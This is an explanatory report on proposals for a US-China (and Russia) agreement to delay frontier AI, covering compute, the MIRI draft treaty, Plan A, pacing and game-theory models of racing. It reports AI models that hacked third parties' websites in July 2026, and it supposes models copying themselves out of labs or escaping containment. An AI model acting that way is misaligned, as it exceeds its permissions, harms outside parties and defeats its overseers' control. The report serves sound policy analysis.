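# Could the United States, China and Russia agree to delay advanced AI research?

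## What would be delayed, and by whom

An agreement to delay advanced AI would commit rival governments to stop or slow work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and their successors. Companies in the United States and China do nearly all of that work, so most proposals begin with those two governments.

Some of the support for a delay comes from inside the industry. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 urging the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank that favors US-China talks on pacing, says that two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, later endorsed the letter. But the China specialist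 Matt Sheehan, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now.

### How companies build frontier models

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a company sets by training. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model can predict an enormous body of text and other data well. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and operate software. The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The research group Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, and about 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released that January.

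The arithmetic runs on specialized chips. A frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of them, and each draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). People in the field call the chips, data centers and electricity together "compute". It is the industry's largest expense, with chips and computing time making up 54 to 62 percent of total spending at the companies for which Epoch has a breakdown. Research staff matter too, but they need compute to test their ideas. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says the past decade has shown that more compute builds better models.

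AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. The Center for American Progress notes that one leading company has said it is already automating the development of its next models. This automation complicates any delay, because a company could make progress by using its existing models as researchers, without a giant training run that outsiders might notice. It could also turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one, if each model speeds up work on the next.

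### Why the danger would cross borders

One danger behind the proposals is loss of control, when people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked third parties' sites. Both companies stopped training their new models, then largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards. Nobody lost control permanently, but the incidents show why distance offers little protection. A system that escapes a laboratory's computers can attack a bank or a power grid in any country over the internet. The Center for American Progress guesses, plausibly, that the Chinese Communist Party worries less about its own laboratories than about an American one rushing out a model under pressure from investors.

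The other danger is a decisive military lead, in which one state's AI becomes so much better at cyberattacks, for example, that its rivals can no longer defend themselves. Anthropic writes that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to hack governments and companies abroad and to strengthen its army. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it is not a neutral source, but the fear of a Chinese lead is common in Washington, and Beijing has a similar fear of an American one.

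These dangers give governments different reasons to act. An uncontrollable system harms both countries no matter which one built it, so a government that fears one has some reason to slow down even if its rival does not. A military lead benefits the country that holds it and threatens the other, so a government that fears falling behind will slow down only if it is confident that its rival is doing the same.

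### Four kinds of delay

A full pause stops frontier development until a set date or until some condition is met. For example, the United States and China might both bar their companies from training models more capable than their current ones for two years.

A cap on training size, or training threshold, allows any development below a fixed number of operations. Scher and Thiergart (2024) use such a cap as one of their test cases in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but they treat size as only a proxy for risk. On Epoch's estimates, a limit of 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would have blocked Grok 4 but allowed R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 took about an eighth of Grok 4's operations, yet it scores higher on Epoch's index of capabilities. The size estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are rough, but the problem is real because developers keep finding ways to build more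 capable models with the same number of operations.

Pacing means deliberately slowing development without stopping it. In their open letter, the employees asked for this but did not define how it would work. One version would require each developer to test a new model for three months before using it to help build the next.

Under a conditional stop, the governments agree in advance on a sign of danger and halt only if it appears. They might agree, for instance, that if any model copies itself out of its developer's computers, both countries will stop training at that level of capability until investigators understand what happened. The Center for American Progress proposes something close to this. It urges the two governments to define a "genuine security threat", a phrase it takes from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, though its version would trigger pacing rather than a full stop.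 A conditional stop is easy to sign because nothing has to halt right away. The difficulty comes later, when one side has to admit that the sign has appeared, perhaps in its own laboratory.

Much of what diplomats discuss as AI safety would not delay AI research. An "AI red phone", a hotline for urgent incidents, would let the two governments warn each other while both kept building. A pledge that humans will always make the decision to use nuclear weapons would restrict how armies use AI, but not its development. In August 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent previewed talks on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, which would limit who gets a model after somebody has built it. Sheehan's own proposal, "AI safety in parallel", has each country improve its safeguards for its own reasons and share some of its testing methods. All of these measures may be worth having, and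 they may build the habits that a harder agreement would need. But a government could accept every one of them without slowing its research, so its acceptance would be little evidence that it would agree to a delay.

### Who could build frontier AI now

Estimates of how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones run from two to nine months. On Epoch's index, which combines many tests into one score, the lag averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025 and ranged from four to fourteen. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which placed above a recent Anthropic flagship model in one public ranking, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead had collapsed.

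That was too strong, at least for the abilities that worry governments most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. But this lag is shrinking too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, cites an American developer's finding from September that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

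The smallest estimates of China's lag behind the US come from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily. It quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the gap at two to three months, and cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of about 3 percent in performance. Such percentages are misleading. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points on Epoch AI's index. That is only about 5 percent of GPT-5's score of 150, but it amounted to four months of progress. At the high end, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the lag could reach nine months as chip restrictions and a crackdown on copying take effect.

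The American lead in released models seems to be about six months, give or take two or three. The true lead may be longer, since American companies hold some models back, but it is still short. Scher and Thiergart acknowledged in 2024 that the United States might not need a foreign partner if export controls and tight security preserved its lead. It could then slow frontier AI development by domestic law, though a six-month lead would leave little room to do so.

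The gap in compute is far greater. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A large data center that the Chinese company Huawei runs at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch also expects Huawei's chips to supply less than 4 percent as much compute in 2026 as chips from Nvidia, the leading American chip designer.

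Smuggling helps explain how Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier with so much less compute. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute through 2025. Anthropic and the House committees also stress distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Sheehan gives more credit to the inventiveness of Chinese researchers. The disagreement matters for any delay. An American stop would let Chinese companies catch up if they mostly invent, but it would slow them too if they mostly copy, because there would be nothing new to copy.

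The United States and China both depend on a handful of suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designs them. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the high-speed memory they use, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Huawei's chips come from a separate Chinese supply chain, which accounted for roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply, though a war over Taiwan would hurt both badly. Having so few suppliers would help anyone trying to police a delay, and Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers.

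Companies would have to carry out any delay their governments agreed to. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones, so Beijing would have more firms to restrain. Many of the Chinese firms also publish their models' weights. An agreement couldn't recall models that thousands of people have already downloaded, so it could delay only their successors. Russia is well behind both countries, but an agreement might still need its signature.

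### The argument for a delay

The case that the United States and China could credibly agree to a delay rests on five premises:

1. The danger is shared: if people lost control of a frontier AI system, both countries would suffer gravely, wherever it happened.
2. Each country would do better if both delayed than if both raced.
3. Both governments believe this.
4. Each side could see if the other cheated.
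5. Each side could answer the cheating before it became decisive.

The second premise is weaker than it may look, because mutual delay can be better for a country than a mutual race while racing alone is better still. In that case, each side has a motive to sign and then cheat, which is why the argument needs the fourth and fifth premises. Those two premises also have to hold together. If a breakout, meaning a secret or sudden return to forbidden work, would become decisive in three months, inspectors who need four months to find it would be too late.

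The third premise concerns belief, and a government can accept the danger and still reject the conclusion. In September 2026 Bessent dismissed a pause, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His objection was that China would not reciprocate, which is compatible with believing that AI is dangerous and that mutual delay would be better than racing. If Bessent meant it literally, evidence of Chinese restraint ought to change the American position. But the remark may have been a convenient reason to do what Washington already wanted, in which case such evidence would change very little.

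## Proposed agreements and what each would stop

The proposals differ in what they would stop, and a government that refuses to pause may still accept a smaller restriction. The strictest is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which would bar the United States and China from training another model as large as DeepSeek's R1. Under Plan A, from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, both countries would keep improving their models until 2035 and then hold them at that level for five years. The proposals with the most support inside the industry would pace development, but most don't specify how fast it should go.

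### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI, an American nonprofit, argues that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, would most likely end in catastrophe if anyone built it with present methods. In November 2025 its governance team drafted a treaty based on that view. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main articles with a commentary on each, and describes the numbers in them as best guesses.

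Article I forbids members from developing superintelligence or allowing work that materially advances toward it. Nobody knows which training run would violate this ban, so the later articles limit what governments can count, mainly training operations and chips.

Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² operations without telling the authorities. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to report the run in advance, open its code and data to review, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, except for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Companies could keep running their existing models but could add no more than 10²³ operations of training.

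These limits are severe. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1 was trained with about four times the maximum computation, and Grok 4 with about 500 times. Scher and colleagues describe the maximum as slightly below the scale of models near the frontier in August 2025. That is accurate for DeepSeek's models but not for the largest American ones, so the American companies that train those would have to shrink their runs far more than DeepSeek would.

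A limit on operations also weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, so developers could then legally train a model that would require breaking the limit today. A single invention can also cut the number faster than this. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold, which is roughly two years' progress at once.

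For this reason Article VIII also restricts research. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. An office of the treaty's technical body would label some of this work "controlled", which governments would monitor, and some "prohibited", which nobody could do, fund, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain unrestricted.

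Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. This article may also be the hardest to defend in an American court. Their nearest precedent is the rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private company. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that rule violates free speech. A 1979 case over a magazine's plan to publish how the hydrogen bomb works could have led to a ruling, but the government dropped it.

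The chip rules would cover clusters much smaller than the giant data centers. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into sites that it declares to the other members. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small owner could train a modest model in private but would struggle to train a forbidden one. Governments would also track new chips from the factory onward and stop production wherever they couldn't track them.

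These rules would offer China something like a reward for joining. Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, so China could expect to buy chips that American export controls now keep from it, provided it let inspectors monitor them. But each transfer of chipmaking machines would need the consent of the treaty's Executive Council, where Washington would have a veto.

The United States and China would be the council's first members, and the council would act only when both agreed. Either could also veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could immediately lower a training threshold or widen the research ban, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Neither country could loosen the limits alone, which is reassuring, but either could block a permanent tightening, which would be needed if research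 continued despite the ban.

Other states would join later, and the draft doesn't settle whether Russia or any of the others would get a seat on the council. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the US and China paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The draft therefore penalizes states that stay out. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips. According to MIRI's *Summary*, Article XII would also let members respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project with sanctions and, if all else failed, with targeted cyber or military attacks. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside Beijing, would declare itself bound by the rules, as it already does with the treaty against the spread of nuclear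 weapons.

The draft has no end date, and its authors expect that the halt could last for decades. They suggest lifting it once there are strong controls on misuse and researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. They don't define these conditions precisely, and they leave the details to world leaders.

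A member could leave after giving twelve months' notice. During that year, the others could take steps to stop it from keeping the means to build superintelligence, and it would have to cooperate. That is a lot to expect of a superpower. The notice period would be least effective against a government that left in order to race, because that government would have the most reason to obstruct.

### Plan A

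Plan A is set out in *AI 2040*, a scenario rather than a legal text, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The scenario describes year by year what the group would like the United States to do and how it thinks other countries would respond. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments make their deal in 2029. As in MIRI's draft, they take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centers that both sides can inspect. The authors estimate that the governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. How long the deal would be safe depends partly on what a country could do with the chips that remain hidden.

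MIRI's treaty would stop general-purpose AI from improving as soon as it took effect, but Plan A would let companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba keep training better models through the early 2030s, under a ceiling on their capabilities. Both countries would raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, and the resulting models would be available worldwide. The ceiling would stop rising around 2035, when the models match top human experts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that the governments would then put vast numbers of these models to work on alignment.

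MIRI's team and the AI Futures Project disagree about whether people can safely get useful work out of AI that strong. Plan A would confine the systems to guarded data centers with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, while AIs from other companies and countries watched everything they did. Scher and colleagues call any reliance on AI to solve alignment an irresponsible gamble, since a system weak enough to be safe may be too weak to solve the problem, and a stronger one may not be controllable. The hacking incidents of July 2026 support their concern. But OpenAI and Anthropic were working under commercial pressure that Plan A is meant to remove, so their failures don't prove that a slower and better guarded project would fail too.

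The AI Futures Project's Plan A would have companies publish their research on better training methods, whereas MIRI would ban that research. Companies that had to share their discoveries would have less reason to race for them, but publication would also make every discovery available to anyone with hidden chips. Regulators would also try to make most progress come from larger training runs, which inspectors can see, rather than from better algorithms, which they often can't. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal, in which joint regulation means neither country has to worry that the other is cutting corners.

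The other countries would join as observers with little say. In return they would get access to the models, data centers on their own territory and a share of the wealth the models produce. This is a friendlier offer than MIRI's, but neither plan would give these countries an equal vote.

Research would restart in 2040 only if researchers had solved alignment by then. Otherwise the pause could continue, and Astral Codex Ten would wait until 2100 if necessary, although it doubts that a deal that only delayed AI would survive for fifty years. In the scenario, governments become confident enough around 2040 to give AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons before anyone builds superintelligence. Few governments would sign a treaty that ended that way, but they could accept the earlier terms without that ending.

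Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do rather than the number of operations used to train them, but they found that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. A company can count the operations in advance, but it might learn that a model is over a capability ceiling only after the model exists.

### Pacing

The staff letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks the US government only to help develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. The government could grant this request in full without slowing any research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz stresses that the letter calls for preparing for a slowdown, not beginning one.

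The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. But an early count found that only about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of those at Google and its AI laboratory.

The signers also wanted different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee signed despite opposing any stop. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that a phrase like "emerging risks" could refer to today's models breaking out of their test environments or to machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz replies that the ambiguity was deliberate and worth accepting to get the signatures. That is a reasonable trade for a petition, but a negotiator can learn very little from the signatures about which limits the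 signers would accept.

Amodei has since tried to be more specific. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, defined pacing as making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm it. Training would continue. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
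2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible.

He thinks that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior, whereas they can learn a lot from current ones. This is a good argument against early pauses, but it doesn't establish that a year or two would be enough, and the AI Futures Project thinks it would not. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that getting the risk very small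 would take many years. The American lead is far shorter than that, so Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown is not enough without China.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) listed five elements for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. Chinese companies would not have to obey it.

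The same essay called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Within days Amodei seemed to have changed his position. On December 7, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were global, verifiable and included China, and that he warned against a delay by the United States alone. In November he had given three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. A verifiable pause that included China would address only the first. Either Amodei now gives the other two less weight, or he thinks the condition is so unlikely to be met that he gives up little by agreeing to a pause.

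Amodei's version of pacing would also require Beijing to agree to stay behind, a problem that MIRI's draft avoids. He wrote in September that pacing could give developers more time without sacrificing the American lead, and in November he restated the third step as seeking coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Washington may like those terms. Scher and colleagues openly accept that their treaty would give up the American lead, which makes it harder to persuade Washington to sign but easier, at least in principle, to persuade Beijing.

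Neither the letter nor Amodei's three steps specify a rate of progress, or a date or event that would end the slowdown. Before two governments could sign anything, they would have to choose what to regulate, such as the size of training runs, the time between models or the share of research that AI systems do themselves. Each choice would hurt different companies. The governments would also have to decide what counts as verifiable and whether "global" means that Russia, or any other country, could hold up the deal by refusing to sign.

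Lifland's group would reverse Amodei's sequence. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate either Plan A or a longer shutdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing the race. Both Amodei and Lifland's group are guessing about whether China would see a unilateral pause as a sign of good faith or as an opportunity.

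### Smaller steps

Some proposals ask for much less. Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would not require either country to hold back. The Center for American Progress goes a little further, asking the two governments to define a "genuine security threat" that would trigger pacing.

In the newest proposal, made on November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. All three countries belong to the G20, so Russia would be present from the start, which neither MIRI's draft nor Plan A provides for. But these commitments would not limit how fast a country could build more capable models.

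MIRI includes modest measures as the early stages of its own treaty. In its *Summary*, the two countries first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and begin to track chips at home. Next they open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before major training runs. After that, they negotiate limits and test ways to check them. Advance notice of training runs is the most valuable of these steps. It would not slow either country down, but each government would learn how much the other was building, which it would need to know before agreeing to a cap.

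### A large gain without a large training run

A company with a strong model might find a way to make it much better without a large training run. It could let the model work on each problem for days instead of minutes, or have hundreds of copies divide the work and check one another. Running a finished model like this is called inference, and it does not change the model's weights. The company might then train the model a little further on the best answers and repeat the process. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that rapid growth in inference could undermine rules based on training compute. It also describes the repeated process as a possible form of recursive self-improvement.

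| Proposal | What it would stop | What it would allow | Who starts | When it ends | Would it stop this company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations; research on better training and chips | Existing models, specialized AI and smaller runs | US and China | No date; exit on 12 months' notice | The further training, probably; the inference, perhaps not |
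| Plan A by the AI Futures Project | Models above a shared ceiling | Improvement up to top-expert level | US and China, in 2029 | Pause from 2035 to 2040, or longer | Yes, if tests reveal the gain |
| Staff letter | Nothing yet | Everything | US government | No term | No |
| Pacing as Amodei describes it | Unchecked progress, at a rate still to be set | Continued training | Companies, then democracies, then others | No date | Perhaps, if it is American |
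| Sheehan's parallel safety | Nothing by agreement | Everything, subject to each country's own law | Each country separately | No term | No |
| Center for American Progress | Nothing until an agreed threat appears, then fast progress | Everything until then | US and China | No date | Only if the gain counts as a threat |
| Manchester Compact | No research, as outlined | Development under human oversight | G20, in 2027 | No term | No, though it might have to disclose the risk |

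MIRI's draft covers the second half of the case well. Any further training above 10²² operations would need permission from both countries' inspectors, and the company could use only approved techniques. The draft is less clear about the first half. Article II's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that doesn't change a trained model, such as better prompting, and Article VIII lists improvements to training methods as restricted research but doesn't mention inference. Yet the commentary says the ban would have to cover advances in inference too. The company's lawyers would therefore cite the articles to dispute a ban that inspectors would defend by citing the commentary. The head of the technical body could settle the dispute for thirty days, after which the company's own government could veto the ruling.

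The draft has this gap because of when it was written. In August 2025, it was not obvious to Scher and colleagues that running existing models could advance AI research much, so they focused on training and left inference largely alone. They warned that once models could do this, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means. A year later, Amodei wrote that AI progress had accelerated drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation. If he is right, the draft needs those controls on inference before anyone signs it.

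Plan A would do better because its ceiling applies to what a model can do, regardless of how it gained that ability. Much would still depend on the tests, because a model might fall below the ceiling when it works on a problem for an hour and above it when a thousand copies work for a week. Regulators would therefore have to specify the amount of inference as well as the level of ability. The company would also have to publish its method, so a successful trick would spread to everyone, including anyone with a hidden data center.

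Amodei's speed limit comes closest to targeting the danger itself, since it is aimed at AI that improves AI. An evaluator who worked inside the company every day could notice the new method even if the company never did a large training run. So far, though, this applies only to American companies that let evaluators in. If a Chinese company made the same gain, Washington might never learn of it, because the data center would look the same from outside.

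## When delaying together is better for each side than racing

A government that agreed to a binding delay would give up some chance of building the most powerful AI first. It would do so willingly only if it expected to end up better off, which depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is and what it expects its rival to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, has two standard games that fit this problem. Distrust leads to a bad result in both, but a promise to delay can hold without penalties for breaking it in only one.

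### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Betraying the other shortens a suspect's sentence whatever the other does, so both betray, and both spend longer in prison than if they had stayed silent. Agreeing beforehand to stay silent wouldn't help, because each would still gain by breaking the agreement.

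In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits gets nothing. If each is confident that the other will hunt the stag, neither gains by switching to rabbits, so an agreement can hold. If they doubt each other, both chase rabbits, and again neither gains by switching alone.

An AI race could be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. It is a prisoner's dilemma if each country would rather race even after its rival had stopped, and an agreement then needs penalties large enough to cancel the gain from cheating. It is a stag hunt if each would rather stop once it was sure that its rival had stopped, and then each mainly needs proof that the other side has done so. In both games, a country's best response to a rival that races is to race too, so Bessent's remark that America can't pause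 because China won't doesn't show whether he would want to pause if China did.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that winning the race alone is worth 100 to a country and losing is worth 0. A catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, lowers each country's payoff by D, whoever caused it.

If both countries delay, the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent. If no catastrophe occurs, each has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of 50. If only one races, the risk is 25 percent, and without a catastrophe the racer's expected payoff is 90 and the other country's is 10. If both race, they cut corners to keep up with each other, and the risk rises to 40 percent. Without a catastrophe, each again has an expected payoff of 50.

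A country's expected payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the payoff it expects in that case, minus the chance of catastrophe times D. If both sides delay, this is 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × D, or 47.5 − 0.05D.

| What the country and its rival do | Risk of catastrophe | Expected payoff | If D = 50 | If D = 125 | If D = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both delay | 5% | 47.5 − 0.05D | 45 | 41.25 | 37.5 |
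| It races, its rival delays | 25% | 67.5 − 0.25D | 55 | 36.25 | 17.5 |
| It delays, its rival races | 25% | 7.5 − 0.25D | −5 | −23.75 | −42.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 30 − 0.4D | 10 | −20 | −50 |

Both countries do better if they both delay than if they both race, whatever the value of D, so the second premise of the argument for a delay is easy to satisfy here. But at D = 50, each country would break an agreement to delay, because racing gives it 55 instead of 45 if its rival delays, and 10 instead of −5 if its rival races. The game is a prisoner's dilemma for any D below 100.

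From 100 to 150, the countries are in a stag hunt, where each delays only if it expects the other to. Above 150, a country does better by delaying whether or not its rival does. If the rival races, the country that delays may well lose, but joining the race would raise the risk of a catastrophe from 25 to 40 percent, and it fears that added risk more than losing.

When D is between 100 and 150, a higher D means a government needs less confidence that its rival will delay. At D = 110, it should delay only if it thinks the chance of its rival delaying is at least 75 percent. At D = 140, a 16 percent chance is enough. Inspectors would therefore matter most to governments that only slightly preferred mutual delay.

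Governments act on their own estimates of the risks. In the earlier case of D = 50, where a lone racer runs a 25 percent risk, racing is always the better choice. But if a government believes that risk is above about 32 percent, its best reply to delay is to delay too. If Washington's estimate were 35 percent and Beijing's were 25, Washington would prefer to keep an agreement and Beijing would prefer to break it. Washington would expect this and race as well.

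The harm from a catastrophe that killed everyone would presumably be far more than 50 on this scale. At D = 1,000, a lone racer's risk has to exceed only about 8.5 percent. A philosophy teacher makes a similar point with a simpler model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. In that model, the race becomes a stag hunt once the risk exceeds W ÷ (W + D), where W is the value of winning. The threshold is 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

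That model makes delay look somewhat too attractive, because it assumes that if neither country builds superintelligence, nobody misses out on cures and no danger remains. One commenter also pointed out that a leader who expected AI to abolish aging might put an enormous value on winning. Still, several heads of American AI companies have put the risk at 10 percent or more, and a government that believed them would need only a fairly ordinary fear of extinction to be in a stag hunt, where each side does best if both delay.

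### What formal models add

The example fixes the risks in advance, but countries in a race would choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, each with some level of skill, and each decides how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The less care the winner took, the more likely a disaster is. The model also includes "enmity", which at its maximum makes a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

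Surprisingly, a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. Suppose two teams have maximum enmity, and skill varies by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution. The paper's formulas give a zero risk of disaster if neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own. The risk is 33 percent if each knows only its own skill, and 42 percent if both know everything, because a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut corners to stay ahead. More competitors usually increase the risk too. With five teams instead of two, the risk when no team knows anyone's skill rises from zero to 60 percent.

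This is a problem for proposals to put inspectors in laboratories, since inspectors would reveal how close the two countries are. But this model assumes that the team with the best score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck, so the weaker side sometimes wins. They find that open knowledge of both sides' abilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead is nearly decisive. In their main example, openness and secrecy are equally dangerous when a lead worth a tenth of all possible precautions wins about 65 percent of the time. When luck matters more than that, openness is safer, because a country that sees it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

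They find examples of both effects in the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information could have prevented much of that race. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 started the space race by accurately showing that the two countries were close.

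The United States and China are only months apart in AI, so the Sputnik case may be the better guide to what would happen if inspections began and the agreement then collapsed. It is less useful for judging whether inspections would help keep an agreement in force, because neither model lets the countries make one. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information could have different effects if the countries could make an agreement.

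They also consider a race in which the eventual loser can cause a disaster along the way. Every country then takes less care, because its own precautions protect it less. This race seems closer to AI development than one in which only the winner's model is dangerous, because a laboratory in second place can also lose control of a model.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organization, wrote down a condition for when an agreement can hold. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. Finishing first is worth A and finishing second is worth B. If either country accelerates, both suffer a cost c. A country that doesn't accelerate while its rival does still has a chance x of finishing first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

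(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and a stag hunt when the left side is smaller than c. The left side is the advantage that a country gains by accelerating alone. If x is 10 percent, for example, the shared cost must exceed 40 percent of the gap between first and second place before an agreement can hold without penalties.

In the RAND model, a country never delays while its rival races, however great the harm from racing, because the harm is the same whether one country races or both do. The LessWrong post makes the same assumption. In the worked example, a second racer adds 15 percentage points of risk, which is the only reason a country would ever delay alone. How much danger a second racer adds is therefore important, but hard to determine. It might add little if the leader were already moving recklessly, but a lot if it made a careful leader hurry.

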